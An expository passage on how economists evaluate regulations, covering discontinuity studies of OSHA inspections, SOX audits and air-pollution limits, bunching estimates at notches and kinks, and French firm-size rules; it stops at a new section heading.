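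Li and Singleton also tested the cutoff in states that took part in the survey but not the inspection program. As expected, inspections did not jump at the cutoff in those states. The DART rate fell by 0.28 (standard error 0.28). Chance could easily produce a fall of that size, but it is about 70 percent of the adjusted fall of 0.40 in states with the program.

Li and Singleton could link only about 83 percent of the sites that OSHA's files listed as inspected to their injury records. If the linkage missed the same share of inspections throughout, the true jump in inspections was 0.227 / 0.827 = 0.274, and the estimated effect of an inspection shrinks to −0.365 / 0.274 = −1.33. Employers also report their own injuries, and a manager might record fewer of them after an inspection. Li and Singleton think this unlikely, partly because OSHA rarely cited sites for bad records when it inspected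 them again, and did so about equally often on both sides of the cutoff.

### The lottery inside the program

Many of OSHA's 81 area offices could not inspect every site on their list, so they entered the number they could manage and software picked that many at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery as an experiment. They estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. Serious injuries are those that caused days away from work, a narrower category than DART.

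The analysis planned in advance gave a weaker result. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the research, reports that selection in the lottery reduced such injuries by 3 percent over four years (p = 0.07). OSHA inspected about 80 percent of the selected sites, which implies a reduction of about 4 percent per inspection. That estimate is probably too low, because OSHA also inspected some of the other sites later. By the fourth year after the lottery, it had inspected 78 percent of the selected sites and 28 percent of the rest, so selection had changed the inspection status of only about half the sites. Dividing 3 percent by 0.5 gives 6 percent, but this correction is rough because the later inspections had less time to reduce injuries.

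In an online appendix, Johnson and colleagues also ran an RD at the program's cutoffs. Sites just above the primary cutoff were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected and had about 7 percent fewer serious injuries in the year after OSHA drew up the list. Dividing the injury reduction by the increase in inspection probability gives a reduction of about 22 percent per inspection, more than twice the lottery estimate.

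| Estimate | Sites | Outcome | Effect of one inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Singleton, RD | Near the primary cutoff | DART rate in the first calendar year after the inspection cycle | About −20% |
| Johnson and colleagues, RD | Near the primary cutoff | Days-away injuries in the year after listing | About −22% |
| Johnson and colleagues, lottery | Across the lists, where offices drew sites at random | Days-away injuries over five years | −9% |

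Johnson and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap. The RD estimates the effect for sites near the cutoff, whereas the lottery also covers sites far above it. The lottery estimate also averages over several years, during which the benefit may fade, as Li and Singleton's results suggest. Sampling error could account for much of the rest. The 7 percent figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the interval for the effect of an inspection runs from roughly a 44 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase, which easily includes a 9 percent reduction.

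The lottery therefore supports the RD on the direction of the effect but doesn't confirm its size. If OSHA had applied the 20 percent estimate from the cutoff to every listed site for five years, it would probably have expected about twice the benefit it got.

Johnson and colleagues also tested the exclusion restriction, which a fuzzy RD normally has to assume. It would fail if managers of listed sites improved safety because they feared a visit. Among listed sites not chosen in the lottery, those just above the primary cutoff had no fewer injuries than those just below it. One reason may be that OSHA didn't tell sites they were on the target list until an inspector arrived.

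*Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016), prepared for the US Department of Labor, yielded almost no information about the same program's effects. Peto, Hoesly and colleagues ran both a randomized trial and an RD and found no significant effects in either. Their RD used only the 2008 inspection lists and had 1,426 sites within the bandwidth of the primary cutoff. Li and Singleton also found no significant effect when they restricted their own data to the survey behind those lists.

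The randomized trial covered 2,520 sites and measured results through follow-up inspections, but an administrative error left 215 control sites off the follow-up schedule. In the part of the trial that tested inspections, 55 percent of control sites never had a follow-up, compared with 27 percent of treated sites. The missing data raised the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect from 12.5 to 21.3 percent of the average DART rate. Across both designs, Peto and colleagues could rule out only very large benefits, such as an inspection lowering the DART rate by more than 40 percent.

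### Press releases about safety violations

OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces in a year, so much of their influence depends on how employers they have not inspected respond. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff of $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in the other three. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoffs to study how a release about one employer affected others nearby.

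This design compares the neighbors of workplaces just above a cutoff with the neighbors of workplaces just below it. Suppose OSHA fines one factory $39,000 and another $41,000, and issues a press release only about the second. If the two factories' neighbors would otherwise have been alike, the difference in the violations found at their later inspections is the effect of the publicity.

Johnson found that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers, a fall of 73 percent. Those figures imply that an inspector would have found about 2.3 violations at such a site without the release. Earlier research that Johnson cites found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site by 28 to 48 percent. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need at least 40 more inspections to match the improvement from one press release. The article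 as published in 2020 puts that number at 210, so the exact number should be treated with caution.

To measure harm as well as violations, Johnson also looked at inspections that OSHA opened because of a death or another very serious accident. These became less common among the neighbors too. Compliance improved only in areas with strong unions, whether or not the workplace itself had one. Johnson's explanation is that workers there could use the bad publicity to press their own employers for safer conditions.

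OSHA did not announce the penalty cutoffs, so employers had no reason to bargain for a fine just below one, such as $39,900. But OSHA staff knew the cutoffs and set the penalties, so an official who wanted to publicize a particularly careless employer could have raised its fine above a cutoff. Sorting by the regulator damages an RD as much as sorting by firms, and keeping the cutoffs secret from the public does not prevent it.

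The outcome also has a weakness, because OSHA records violations only at sites it inspects. If a press release encouraged workers nearby to complain, OSHA would inspect a different mix of sites afterward, and the comparison would reflect that change as well as any improvement in safety. The fall in serious accidents is reassuring, since these accidents are hard to hide and prompt inspections themselves.

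### An audit rule and share values from before it

Companies did know the cutoff in one case from financial regulation. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess their company's internal financial controls and an outside auditor to check the assessment. From late 2004, the rule applied to US companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million. Regulators gave smaller companies an extension and renewed it several times.

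A company can lower its float, for example by buying back shares from outsiders. If the companies that expect the highest compliance costs lower their float to keep it below the line, a comparison based on 2004 float understates what the rule would cost a typical company of that size.

In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev dealt with this by using each company's float from 2002, which companies could not change once they learned that the audit rule would start at $75 million. The 2002 float predicts whether the rule covered a company in 2004 but does not fully determine it, because share prices moved in between, so the design is fuzzy.

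Suppose, hypothetically, that the rule covered 50 percent of companies whose 2002 float was just under $75 million and 85 percent of those just over, and that audit costs in 2004 averaged $210,000 more for the second group. Dividing that difference by the 35-percentage-point jump in coverage gives $210,000 / 0.35 = $600,000, which would be the rule's cost to a company covered because of its 2002 float. Companies that avoided the rule by shrinking are still grouped by their 2002 float, so their avoidance reduces the jump in coverage without making the two groups different.

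Iliev found that section 404 raised audit fees, made companies report their earnings more conservatively and, on balance, lowered the market value of small companies. Their investors apparently thought the better accounts were worth less than they cost.

The longer before the rule a company's float was measured, the less well it predicts whether the rule covers the company, and the noisier the estimate becomes. The $75 million line also brought earlier deadlines for filing annual reports, so some of the measured cost may come from those deadlines. The estimate applies only to companies with a float of about $75 million in their first years under the rule. For much larger companies, the burden is probably lighter relative to their size, and the audits may well be more useful.

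### Air pollution limits

The US Clean Air Act limits the concentration of several pollutants in outdoor air. When an area exceeds a limit, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can designate it "nonattainment". The area then faces stricter plans for cutting pollution and can lose federal money and permits. Economists have used these designations for decades to study how regulation affects pollution and how pollution affects people.

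In *Does Air Quality Matter?* (2005), Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone studied nonattainment (a county's failure to meet federal air quality limits) in the 1970s, when the limits applied to all suspended particles. They used the designations to isolate changes in pollution caused by regulation, and one of their checks compared counties close to the limits. Their results imply that a 1 percent fall in particles raised house prices by about 0.2 to 0.35 percent.

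Later work has questioned whether economists correctly identified which counties faced stricter rules in the 1970s. *The Impact of the Clean Air Act on Particulate Matter* reports that researchers have usually counted a county as nonattainment if any monitor in it exceeded a limit, although the official designations applied to larger air-quality regions. In data from 1969 to 1978, nonattainment is associated with a fall in particles of 6.0 micrograms per cubic meter under the usual definition and 10.2 under the official one. The larger figure isn't necessarily the true effect, because the official definition fails the requirement that pollution in attainment and nonattainment counties would have followed parallel trends without the rule.

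The best recent evidence concerns fine particles (PM2.5), which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Sager and Singer (2025), in *Clean Identification?*, studied a limit that took effect in 2005. An area violated the limit if its annual readings averaged more than 15 micrograms per cubic meter over three years, normally 2001 to 2003. The EPA put 208 counties in nonattainment. Sager and Singer combined the official readings with pollution estimates for a grid of roughly one-kilometer squares, based on satellites, ground monitors and models of atmospheric chemistry.

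Many earlier studies used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in regulated places with the change in unregulated ones. Sager said on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that, by this method, nonattainment cut fine particles by about 10 percent. But dirtier places were getting cleaner faster than others even where no new rule applied. When Sager and Singer tested the method using only places that met the limit, they still found an apparent effect of regulation.

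They therefore tried three alternatives. One was an RD at the 15-microgram cutoff, and another adjusted directly for the link between a place's starting pollution and its later trend. The third, which they prefer, matched neighborhoods in nonattainment areas with equally polluted neighborhoods elsewhere. Such matches exist because the rule usually covers a whole metropolitan area if one of its counties exceeds the limit, so nonattainment areas include some neighborhoods with fairly clean air. Matching gave an estimated reduction of 0.4 micrograms over five years, or about 3 percent. The other two estimates were statistically indistinguishable from this one, and all three methods passed the test that difference-in-differences had failed.

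Agreement among methods that rely on different assumptions is stronger evidence than any one of them alone, which is especially important here because the RD has weaknesses. Only about a fifth of US counties had monitors, and every county in a nonattainment area is assigned the highest reading in that area, so there are far fewer independent cases than counties. States also had plenty of warning, since the EPA issued the standard in 1997, before the readings that decided each area's status. The EPA then let states submit newer measurements before the designations took effect, which moved a few counties back into compliance.

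The correction also changes the estimated value of clean air. Sager and Singer associate the cleaner air that followed nonattainment with a 6 percent rise in house prices, and they calculate that a 1 percent fall in fine particles raises prices by about 1.4 percent. This calculation divides the change in prices by the change in pollution. Difference-in-differences exaggerated the fall in pollution, so it gave a lower figure of 0.8 percent.

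### What made the comparisons credible

Precision depended mostly on the number of records near the cutoff. Li and Singleton had about 26,000 within the bandwidth of their adjusted estimate, and their standard error was still 0.8 cases per 100 workers. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so with 2,600 records it would have been about 2.6. An inspection would then have had to prevent about five of the roughly eight cases per 100 workers for the estimate to be distinguishable from zero.

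Researchers also needed an outcome that was recorded the same way on both sides of a cutoff. OSHA asked inspected and uninspected sites the same survey questions. Companies on both sides of the $75 million line disclosed their audit fees and had a share price. If Iliev had instead counted weaknesses in internal controls, covered companies would have looked worse because the rule required them to search for and report weaknesses. The missing follow-ups in the Labor Department's trial showed that randomization does not remove this problem.

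Regulated parties must not be able to adjust the running variable to land on their preferred side of the cutoff. OSHA set its injury cutoffs after the reports were in and kept its penalty cutoffs secret, while Iliev used share values from an earlier date. States knew the air pollution limit in advance, but a three-year average is harder to hold at 14.9 than the number of hogs on a farm is to control, because the average depends on weather and thousands of emitters.

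These requirements can conflict. OSHA kept its primary cutoff for manufacturers at 14 for four survey years in a row, long enough for an attentive manager to learn it. Li and Singleton therefore repeated their analysis using only each site's earliest pair of records, and only where the cutoff was new. The estimate, −1.97, was close to the original, but only 13,101 pairs remained and the standard error tripled to 2.4. The sample in which sorting was least likely was therefore too small to show whether inspections worked.

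## Why regulated parties stop just below a cutoff, and how this is measured

OSHA set each year's injury cutoffs after employers had submitted their reports, so employers had little room to choose which side they fell on. Most legislatures publish a cutoff and leave it in place for years, so a growing firm can anticipate it and decide whether crossing it is worthwhile, and some firms stop just below it. Economists who study taxes have methods to count the parties that do this, which is called bunching, and they use the count to estimate what those parties would give up to stay below the cutoff. They broadly agree on how to look for bunching, but not on how much they can infer from it.

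### Notches and kinks

A cutoff is a notch if crossing it makes a party's total cost jump, and a kink if crossing it changes only the cost of each further unit. An ordinary income tax has kinks. If the rate is 10 percent on income up to $50,000 and 20 percent on income above that, someone who earns $50,001 pays 20 cents on the last dollar, and the tax on the first $50,000 stays the same.

Most regulatory cutoffs are notches, because crossing them triggers a whole set of duties at once, as when a firm hires its 50th employee. Public benefits can also create notches. *Buenas Notches*, a paper on notches in tax systems, gives the example of Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes, which a household loses entirely if it earns too much. Some rules combine a notch with a kink. If a firm with 50 or more workers must spend $100 a year on safety training for each of them, the rule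 costs nothing at 49 workers, $5,000 a year at 50 and another $100 a year for each additional worker. If the rule counted only the workers from the 50th onward, it would create only a kink.

Pakistan's income tax used to consist of notches, because each bracket had its own rate and that rate applied to all of a person's income. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied it using the records of everyone who filed a personal return from 2006 to 2008. Some invented figures show how strong the incentive is. Say that the rate is 10 percent for incomes up to 500,000 rupees and 12 percent, on the entire income, for anyone above that. A person who earns 500,000 keeps 450,000, but one who earns 505,000 keeps only 444,400. The higher earner does not catch up until

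500,000 + (jump in tax at the cutoff / share kept above it) = 500,000 + 10,000 / 0.88 = 511,364

Anyone who earns between 500,000 and 511,364 rupees could work less and take home more. Economists call this income range strictly dominated. People who understand the schedule and can adjust their income should never be in it, however they feel about work. Because a notch creates such a range and a kink does not, a notch can cause bunching even among people who would hardly react to an ordinary change in tax rates.

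In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule and one with kinks, which in effect removed the notches. Kleven and Waseem found that the bunching at the old cutoffs disappeared. Small clusters appeared at some of the new kinks, but none were statistically significant.

### How far a party will shrink

A simple model shows which parties stop at a notch. Let c\* be the size a firm would choose without the rule, and T the cutoff. Any other size, c, means less profit, and a convenient way to write the loss is

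loss = (k/2) × (ln(c/c\*))²

The natural logarithm, ln, expresses the change in size as roughly a proportion, so a 10 percent cut counts as about −0.10. The constant k sets how quickly profit falls as the firm moves from its best size. The loss depends on the square because profit is flat at its peak, so a very small change in size barely reduces profit. Doubling the change quadruples the loss.

A firm that wants to be larger than T has two sensible choices. It can shrink to just below T, which loses (k/2)(ln(c\*/T))², or it can stay at c\* and pay the fixed cost of complying, F. Shrinking further would lose more profit without saving anything. The firm therefore stops at the cutoff if

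(k/2)(ln(c\*/T))² < F

Multiplying both sides by 2/k, taking the square root and removing the logarithm gives

c\* < T × exp(√(2F/k))

Suppose F = 2 and k = 100, with costs measured as a percentage of the firm's annual profit. The square root is then 0.2, and exp(0.2) is 1.22, so every firm that would have been up to 22 percent above the cutoff stops at the cutoff instead. If the cutoff is 50 employees, that includes firms that would have grown to 61.

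| Preferred size, relative to the cutoff | Loss from shrinking | Cost of complying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% above | 0.12 | 2 | Stop at the cutoff |
| 10% above | 0.45 | 2 | Stop at the cutoff |
| 20% above | 1.66 | 2 | Stop at the cutoff |
| 30% above | 3.44 | 2 | Grow and comply |

The range of firms that stop below the cutoff grows roughly with the square root of the compliance cost F, so even a light burden can produce noticeable bunching. If F were 0.02 instead of 2, a hundredth of the cost, firms that would otherwise be up to 2 percent above the cutoff would still stop below it. That is about a tenth of the original range. A cluster below the cutoff is therefore poor evidence that a rule is expensive.

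Firms respond less to a kink. Under a charge of m × ln(c/T) on firms above the cutoff, with m = 10, a firm 22 percent above the cutoff would pay 2 if it did not shrink, the same as under the notch. Each firm balances the charge against lost profit, so its best choice is to cut ln(c) by m/k = 0.1, or to stop at the cutoff if that takes a smaller cut. Only firms that would have been up to about 10.5 percent above the cutoff stop there. Dividing the charge by 100 would also divide this range by about 100, leaving a cluster too small to notice.

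Notches and kinks also change the distribution of firm sizes differently. The notch in the example leaves no firms between 50 and 61 employees, because all the firms that would have been that size stay below the cutoff. With the kink, larger firms shrink by about a tenth and fill that range.

### Counting the parties that moved

Real distributions are messier, so researchers need an estimate of the counterfactual distribution, meaning how many firms of each size there would be without the rule. Kleven and Waseem extended a procedure that Chetty and others had used on Danish tax records. They divided incomes into narrow bins of 100 rupees, counted the taxpayers in each, and marked off a range around the cutoff where the notch had clearly changed the counts. They then fitted

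count in bin j = β₀ + β₁zⱼ + β₂zⱼ² + … + βₚzⱼᵖ + (a separate term for each bin in the marked range) + error

where zⱼ is the income in bin j. The separate terms fit the bins in the marked range exactly, so those bins have no influence on the curve. Dropping the terms and extending the curve through the range gives the counts to expect without a notch.

Take a country where the curve predicts 100 firms at every size near a cutoff of 50 employees.

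| Employees | Firms expected | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 49 | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| 50 | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| 51 | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| 52 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| 53 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The excess mass is 60 firms and the missing mass is 30 + 20 + 10 = 60. The match suggests that firms from just above the cutoff moved to just below it. If they did, they gave up a total of 30 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 10 × 3 = 100 jobs. If the missing mass were 75 instead, the other 15 firms might have closed or moved abroad because of the rule, or the curve might be too high.

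Kleven and Waseem expect few parties just above a notch to exit, because they can keep nearly everything they had by moving down slightly. Farther up, exiting becomes more attractive relative to shrinking. Kleven and Waseem cannot detect these exits with their curve, because they fit it to counts from above the marked range, and the exits have already lowered those counts.

The result also depends on the researcher's choice of the marked range and of p, the degree of the polynomial. Kleven and Waseem chose values that made the counterfactual look credible and then tried others. If the range is too narrow and the researcher treats sizes 47 and 48 as unaffected when some cautious owners stop there, the counterfactual curve will be too high and the estimated excess at 49 too small.

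People report round numbers more often than others, whether or not a rule applies. At a cutoff of 50 employees, careless rounding would add firms at exactly 50 and hide part of the missing mass. Kleven and Waseem adapted the procedure to account for this.

When the same parties appear in the data every year, each year's count partly repeats the previous one, because a firm that held back at 49 last year is likely to be near 49 this year too. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, shows that this persistence, along with exits, can bias the standard estimates. In simulations using household incomes, the usual tests detected bunching too often, and in data on charities the standard method overestimated it. Marx recommends following the same parties over time.

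### From a count to a cost

Kleven and Waseem convert the excess into a response using the approximation

excess mass ≈ (parties expected at each size) × (average response)

In the example, the average response is 60 / 100 = 0.6 employees. This is how far above the cutoff the bunching reaches on average, counting firms that would give up three workers to avoid the rule and firms that would give up none. Writing Δ for the response, and measuring it from 49, the largest exempt size, a researcher can turn the notch formula around to get the cost:

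F = (k/2) × (ln((49 + Δ)/49))²

The counts provide Δ, which determines only the ratio F/k. In a tax study, the researcher knows from the law how much the tax jumps and solves for how readily people respond. Economists usually report this response as an elasticity, the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1 percent. In a study of regulation, the cost of the rule is unknown, so the researcher must get k from other evidence, such as how profit varies with firm size. Doubling k doubles the estimated cost. Economists have nevertheless used bunching to estimate the cost of rules such as the French ones that start at 50 employees.

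With k = 100, a response of 0.6 employees implies that the rule costs about 0.007 percent of profit, or $70 for a firm that earns $1 million. But some firms shrank from 52 employees to 49 to avoid the rule. According to the model, this reduced their profit by 0.18 percent, so they must have expected the rule to cost at least that much, or $1,800 for a firm that earns $1 million. If the rule costs other firms as much, all the firms with 50 or 51 employees should have shrunk too, but most did not. Either the rule costs those firms much less or something kept them from adjusting.

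### Parties that do not adjust

Economists call such obstacles frictions. An owner may be unable to dismiss anyone until a contract ends, or may not have heard of the rule. In the model, a friction works like an extra cost, A, that a firm pays only if it changes its plans. The firm then stops at the cutoff if doing so reduces its profit by less than F − A. If F = 2 and A = 1, the firms that stop there are those that had planned to be up to 15 percent above the cutoff, instead of up to 22 percent. If A is 2 or more, no firm stops there, although complying with the rule is as expensive as before.

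Frictions may explain why kinks so often have no visible effect. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found bunching in US tax returns at only two kinks, the income at which people start to owe tax and the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers. Only the self-employed bunched at the second. Saez shows that a simple model of tax evasion can account for this, so most of them may have changed what they reported rather than how much they worked.

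At a kink, a researcher cannot distinguish parties that respond strongly but face large frictions from parties that respond weakly and face none, because both produce the same small cluster. A notch provides a second piece of evidence. Since no one should choose the strictly dominated range, the people still in it show how common frictions are. Kleven and Waseem found that about 90 percent of the wage earners who would normally have had incomes in those ranges were still there, as were 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. They correct for this with

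bunching without frictions = observed bunching / (1 − share who do not adjust)

so that bunching would be about 10 times larger for wage earners and two to five times larger for the self-employed.

To apply the same correction to the example, suppose that any firm with 50 employees would be better off with one fewer, so the 70 that stayed there did so because of frictions. If frictions hold back 70 percent of firms at every size, the excess without them would be 60 / 0.3 = 200 firms, and the response would be two employees. Kleven and Waseem regard this as a lower limit. A firm farther above the cutoff gains less by moving down, so a smaller friction is enough to stop it, and the share that does not adjust probably rises with size. For an upper limit, they assume that frictions explain why any firm remains in the affected range. The response is then the distance from the cutoff to the point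 where the observed and expected counts meet again. In the example, firms are missing up to a size of 52, so the upper limit is three employees, measured from the largest exempt size.

| Assumption about the firms that stayed above the cutoff | Response, in employees | Implied cost of the rule, as % of profit |
|---|---|---|
| None faced frictions | 0.6 | 0.007 |
| Frictions held back 70% at every size | 2 | 0.08 |
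| Frictions explain all of them | 3 | 0.18 |

All three rows use the same counts and the same value of k, but the response varies by a factor of five. The cost depends on the square of the response, so it varies by a factor of more than 20.

The Pakistani results show why researchers need to estimate the underlying response separately from the amount of bunching. Bunching was large and sharp, and would have been far larger without frictions, but the elasticities were only about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and smaller for wage earners. Bunching was large because the notches created a very strong incentive. Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with the wages that employers reported and found that roughly two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings.

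Inexperience seems to have been one of the frictions. People who had filed returns before were less likely to be in a dominated range, but those who had already been in one were more likely to be in one again. If firms learn about regulations similarly, bunching in the first years of a rule will understate how many parties eventually avoid the rule.

Frictions can also spread a cluster out. A firm that grows by opening a second shop cannot choose between 49 and 50 employees as freely as one that hires one person at a time. In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, Anagol, Davids and colleagues model parties that can choose only from a few randomly available sizes. Their model produces a loose cluster around a kink and leaves some parties above a notch, as in most real data. They use the tax records of small businesses in South Africa to estimate both the elasticity and how sparse the available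 choices are. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* instead sets a limit on the loss people will tolerate before they adjust, and calculates the range of true responses consistent with the observed one.

### Why the size of a cluster is hard to interpret

Even without frictions, a researcher who wants to measure the response at a kink has a more basic problem. The excess mass is

excess = ∫ h(c) dc, from T to T + Δ

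where h(c) is the number of parties that would have chosen size c without the kink. Every party in that interval has moved to T, and parties from farther up have moved down to fill the space above it. Nobody can observe h(c) inside the interval, so there is one equation with two unknowns, h and Δ. A large cluster could mean that parties respond strongly, or that unusually many of them wanted to be about that size anyway.

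Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, prove that a cluster of incomes at a kink cannot identify the elasticity without further assumptions. For any income distribution with such a cluster, and any positive elasticity, some set of preferences reproduces the distribution exactly. More data or a smaller kink does not solve this problem. In their example, people keep all of each extra dollar they earn up to $20,000 and 84 cents of each dollar above it. Elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 all fit the same data. If the elasticity is 0.2, the people in the cluster would have earned between $20,000 and about $20,700 without the kink. If it is 0.8, they would have earned between $20,000 and about $23,000, with about a quarter as many people at each income level.

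Fitting a polynomial means using the counts outside the interval to guess what the counts inside it would be without the cutoff. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2017) note in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* that Chetty and others assumed the density was flat across the interval, while Saez assumed it was a straight line. Either assumption is a good approximation if the interval is short, but the interval's length depends on the elasticity, which the researcher is trying to estimate.

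Bertanha and colleagues propose limiting only how steep the density can be and reporting every response consistent with that limit. Suppose there are 600 extra firms at a kink and 100 firms at each size on either side. If the density is flat, the response is 600 / 100 = 6 employees. If the number of firms can change by at most 10 from one size to the next, the response must lie between 5.3 and 7.4 employees. The lower figure assumes the density rises toward the middle of the interval as steeply as the limit allows, and the higher figure assumes it falls equally steeply. If the number can change by 17, the density could fall to zero inside the interval, so the response has no upper limit.

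Bertanha and colleagues applied these methods to the Earned Income Tax Credit. For self-employed married people, Saez's approximation gives an elasticity of 0.77. A conservative limit on steepness shows only that it is at least 0.48, and a model that also uses taxpayers' characteristics gives 0.55. Under one standard formula, an elasticity of 0.77 would justify a top tax rate of 37 percent, while an elasticity of 0.48 would justify 48 percent. For self-employed unmarried people, the estimates hardly depended on the method. Bertanha and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try several sets of assumptions and see whether the answer changes.

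*Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (Goff, 2026) lets parties differ in how strongly they respond and estimates the average response among those that bunch. If larger sizes are always rarer, as they usually are among firms, the flat-density calculation overstates how many parties would have been in the interval, so it gives a lower limit on how far they moved. To get an upper limit too, Goff assumes the distribution is "bi-log-concave", which restricts how quickly the density can rise or fall, given the shares of cases below and above each point.

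A researcher can check this assumption if a similar distribution without the cutoff is available, such as one from before the rule. Goff extracted the distributions from the graphs in 27 published bunching studies and found that the assumption usually held. A substantial minority failed a formal test, often narrowly, and mainly in studies where the choice was not an amount of money. Regulatory cutoffs often use head counts or physical quantities, so the assumption calls for caution there. Goff's limits are also wider when clusters spread out around the cutoff.

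Song (2024) defends the polynomial method under stricter conditions, showing that a version of it works if the counterfactual density is "analytic", meaning so smooth that its shape in one place determines its shape everywhere. Many familiar distributions, including the normal, have this property. But the counterfactual distribution of firms or taxpayers may not, and the part that matters, near the cutoff, can't be observed.

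Notches are more informative in principle. With a common value of F/k and no frictions, the notch model predicts an empty gap from T up to T × exp(√(2F/k)), so researchers can calculate F/k from the top of the gap without guessing the counterfactual. Blomquist and colleagues prove a similar result for taxes, as do Bertanha and colleagues. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that real data do not contain such gaps. In the example with 49 employees, 240 of the expected 300 firms are still in the affected range, and the researcher again needs the fitted curve to work out how many have left.

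The most convincing remedy is to compare two distributions. Blomquist and colleagues show that a change in the tax schedule can identify the elasticity if people's preferences stay the same and the change alters the rate some of them face. For a regulation, that would mean comparing the distribution of firm sizes before and after the rule, or comparing it with the distribution in a similar country without the rule.

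An accurate estimate of bunching may not predict how people would respond to a different policy. *Bunching at the Kink*, by Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf, studies the start of the "donut hole" in Medicare's drug insurance for older Americans, the level of annual spending above which patients had to pay more of the cost themselves. Several economic models reproduced the bunching at that level but gave very different predictions of how much patients would spend under other insurance contracts.

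### When only a few parties bunch

Tax records contain thousands of people near each cutoff. Some regulations cover a few dozen firms, or a handful of AI developers, and the expected number of bunchers may be two or three. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, shows that the usual method then fails in a misleading way. When bunching is rare, the number of bunchers approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare, independent events. If the expected number is λ, the chance of seeing none is

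P(0) = e^(−λ)

When the count is zero, the usual formulas give zero for both the estimated response and its standard error. The confidence interval is then the single point zero, which looks like precise evidence that nobody responds. Huang simulated samples of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 cases in which people did respond, and recorded how often a 95 percent interval contained the true elasticity.

| Expected number of bunchers | Chance of seeing none | How often the interval was right |
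|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 18–19% |
| 2 | 14% | 86–87% |
| 25 | Almost zero | About 94% |

The result depended on the expected number of bunchers and hardly at all on the sample size, so a dataset of 20,000 firms does not help if the rule gives only two of them a reason to bunch.

Huang also constructs intervals from exact probabilities, which contained the true elasticity at least 99 percent of the time in these simulations. But the intervals are too wide to be very informative. With two or fewer expected bunchers, they covered nearly the whole range of elasticities that Huang allowed, from 0.1 to 2.

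A stronger incentive would produce more bunchers, but it would also lengthen the interval in which nobody can observe the counterfactual. For a density with a known limit on its steepness, Huang proves that the error of even the best method is, in the worst case, roughly proportional to

1/√(nd) + d

where n is the number of cases and d the strength of the incentive. Collecting more cases shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

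A large cluster can be uninformative too, if most of it has nothing to do with the rule. In one simulation, about 507 of 5,000 cases were at the threshold, but only seven of those were there because of the incentive. Even with the exact rate of unrelated cases as an input, Huang's method could not narrow the range of possible elasticities much, because random variation in the number of unrelated cases can easily exceed seven.

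Huang's proofs concern a kink without frictions, but small counts cause similar trouble at a notch. A count of zero can still be used to set an upper limit on the response. If three bunchers were expected, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−3), or about 0.05, so a zero count is hard to reconcile with an expected number above three. Suppose an industry would normally have four firms spread evenly over sizes up to 10 percent above a notch, and none has stopped at the line. Three expected bunchers would correspond to a response of 7.5 percent. With k = 100, the rule then probably costs these firms less than (100/2) × (ln 1.075)² = 0.26 percent of profit. This limit assumes the firms could adjust freely. If they could not, the rule may cost them much more.

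## Evidence of bunching at firm-size and emissions cutoffs

French company records contain far more cases near a cutoff than most regulators could supply. *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) reports 9,916 firms with exactly 49 employees and only 4,140 with exactly 50 from 1994 to 2000, counting a firm once for each year it was that size. Economists have used this drop to estimate the cost of the French labor rules that start at 50 employees, and their results range from almost nothing to more than 3 percent of national income. Later research suggests that many of the firms at 49 had more employees than they reported.

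### The French rules that start at 50 employees

During the period studied in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016), a French firm with 50 employees had to set up a works council, a committee of elected staff representatives with its own budget. The paper lists seven other duties, including a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing plan, monthly reports to the government on every labor contract, and a more expensive procedure for dismissing ten or more workers at once. Only the works council's minimum budget, a fraction of a percent of payroll, is easy to price. Most of the burden is managers' time, which firms don't record in their accounts.

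Gourio and Roys's counts show how abruptly the number of firms falls.

| Employees | Firms, 1994–2000 |
|---|---|
| 46 | 7,548 |
| 47 | 7,841 |
| 48 | 8,916 |
| 49 | 9,916 |
| 50 | 4,140 |
| 51 | 3,097 |
| 52 | 3,130 |
| 57 | 2,526 |

Besides the peak at 48 and 49 employees, there is a shortage of firms that continues beyond the sizes just above the cutoff. Larger firms are rarer anyway, but at the rate of decline Garicano and colleagues estimate for French manufacturers, the count at 46 employees implies more than 5,000 firms at 57, about twice the actual number. A notch with a fixed cost would explain a gap just above the cutoff, but not a shortage further up. Much of the disagreement about the French rules is about why the shortage continues.

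Firms also tended to stay at 49 employees. Gourio and Roys found that 34 percent of firms with 49 employees were the same size a year later, compared with 17 percent of firms with 40 and 11 percent of firms with 59.

### Two estimates of the cost

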